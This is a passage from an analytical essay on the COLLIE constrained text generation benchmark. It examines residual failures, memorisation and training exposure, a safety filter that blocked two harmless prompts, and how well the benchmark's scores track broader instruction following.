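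One percent of COLLIE's 1,435 different prompts is about 14, so someone with GPT-5's answers could read all its failures in an hour and sort them into bad items, checker errors and real mistakes.

Comparing failures across models would also help. GPT-5 fails 1.0 percent and o3 fails 1.6 percent. If their failures were unrelated, the expected number of prompts that both fail would be

```
1,435 × 0.010 × 0.016 ≈ 0.2
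```

Even three shared failures would therefore suggest that those prompts are unusual. A person would then have to decide whether the prompts are faulty or just difficult. OpenAI's table gives only total scores, so outsiders can't identify shared failures from the published results.

The order of the top models is also weak evidence of which is better. GPT-5's lead over o3-mini is 0.3 points, or about four prompts, which is well within sampling error. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review by Bean and colleagues, which found that only 16 percent of 445 benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

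A few failures may have nothing to do with writing. In 2023, the interface to Google's PaLM-2 blocked two of COLLIE's prompts under its safety rules. Both prompts used constraint values from news articles. One asked for a sentence containing "charged", "been" and "Father". The filter may have associated these words with crimes by priests, although the request was harmless. The other asked for a passage whose paragraphs ended with specific comments on shares of Gramercy Property Trust, such as "An investment in GPT yields 6.6 percent", where GPT is the company's ticker symbol.

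Two of the 1,132 prompts, about 0.2 percent, were blocked. They made little difference when models scored 50 percent, but they would account for nearly a fifth of the failures of a model that scores 99 percent. Evaluators should report blocked prompts separately. Counting them as failures mixes a safety filter's errors with the model's, and dropping them without comment hides a side effect of using real news.

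### Reciting, remembering and practising

All three corpora are public, so models have probably been trained on many of the reference texts. One item's reference text is a passage from the Gospels, which are widely available online. A model that recognised the passage could reproduce it from memory.

Reciting the reference text is the safest answer a model can give, because that text passes the checker even when the program has miscounted its words. But COLLIE is supposed to measure whether a model can compose a text, and a recited answer shows only that it can recall one.

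A model is more likely to recognize the source for some structures than others. In the sample of 100 items, 45 prompts quote words or sentences from Wikipedia, news or books. The 15 passage prompts give the strongest clues because they quote whole sentences. Another 44 contain only numbers or forbidden words from the designers' lists, and the remaining 11 require single words. A request for three sentences of 10 to 17 words doesn't point to a particular source, though a model could still answer it with a famous paragraph of the right length.

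COLLIE's reference texts make recitation fairly easy to detect when a model recites the text in the dataset. The prompt with "concerns", "leanings" and "of" supplies three of 14 words. A model that produced the other 11 exactly as in the news article would almost certainly be remembering them. For passages, the comparison should leave out the quoted endings, because every correct answer contains them. For prompts made only of numbers, an evaluator would have to search a much larger collection of texts, since the model could have recited any of them.

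Recitation probably isn't the main reason scores rose to 99 percent. GPT-4 had probably seen much of Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, yet it did badly on sent02, where the prompt gives three words and their positions. Larger models also tend to memorise more text, so recitation should favour GPT-4.5 over small models, but GPT-5 nano and o3-mini beat it by about 25 points. Their advantage more likely comes from drafting and counting.

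Two other kinds of exposure could still inflate the scores. The dataset, including its prompts and reference texts, has been public since 2023, so later models may have been trained on the test items themselves. Developers may also have trained models on similar tasks. Goldstein and colleagues point out that developers use the same simple, checkable constraints as rewards in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries many answers and learns from those that score well. COLLIE's software suits this purpose because it can produce new prompts and check the answers automatically.

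A model trained this way would compose its answers rather than reproduce memorized ones. The skill would be real, but the score could overstate how well the model handles constraints it wasn't trained on.

Each explanation calls for a different experiment:

- To test for remembered texts or items, extract new values from documents published after the model's training, but keep the 13 structures. A clear drop in the score would point to memory.
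- To test for practice, keep the old corpora and write new structures. COLLIE's grammar could express, for example, a paragraph whose second sentence has exactly nine words and whose last sentence doesn't contain "the". A drop here would suggest that the model had learned the familiar structures too narrowly, provided that the new ones aren't harder in themselves.

Changing the corpus and the structures at the same time would leave the cause of any drop unclear.

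### How close the constraints come to real requests

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people claim it measures. Yao and colleagues present COLLIE as a test of constrained text generation, and its 13 structures are a reasonable, if incomplete, selection of such tasks. OpenAI lists the COLLIE score under "Instruction following", a much broader ability.

OpenAI also has an internal test of instruction following, based on feedback from developers who use its models. OpenAI describes six categories of instruction in it, which can be matched with COLLIE's structures:

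| Category | Example | Nearest COLLIE structure |
|---|---|---|
| Format | answer in XML or Markdown | none |
| Negative instructions | don't ask the user to contact support | para02: forbidden words |
| Order | ask for the user's name, then the email address | para05, pass01: endings in a set order |
| Content | include the amount of protein in a nutrition plan | sent04: required words |
| Ranking | sort the answer by population | none |
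| Overconfidence | admit it if the information isn't available | none |

Even where a COLLIE constraint matches a practical instruction, the match is only approximate, because the constraint keeps the instruction's logical form but replaces its meaning with a string. A model can avoid the word "there" by checking each word as it writes, but to avoid sending users to the support team, it has to recognise every way of suggesting that they contact the team, including "our staff will be happy to help".

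If the two tests measured the same ability, models should rank similarly on both. Across the 13 OpenAI models with both scores, the correlation is about 0.78, so COLLIE does follow the general improvement in models. But some individual comparisons go the other way:

| Model | COLLIE | Internal test (hard prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4.5 | 72.3% | 54.0% |
| o3-mini | 98.7% | 50.0% |
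| o3 | 98.4% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 98.5% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.0% | 64.0% |

o3 scores 26 points higher than GPT-4.5 on COLLIE but nearly 7 points lower on the internal test. Among the seven reasoning models, COLLIE scores span less than 4 points, while internal scores span 21. The correlation between the two scores across those seven models is about 0.48, which could easily be chance with so few models.

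OpenAI chose the internal test's prompts and keeps them private, and they too may contain errors, so GPT-5's score of 64 percent doesn't prove that the model disobeys a third of developers' instructions. The comparison does show that following that test's instructions takes more than the ability to count and place words.

Taking values from real text makes the lengths and words in the tests typical of published writing, but it doesn't make the requests typical of what people ask for. A better corpus wouldn't fix this, because the requests come from the constraint structures, which people wrote.

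Constraints on actions are even less like the ones in COLLIE. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* cites CCTU, a 2026 test in which models must use software tools while obeying several constraints. No model completed more than 20 percent of the tasks when completion required obeying every constraint.
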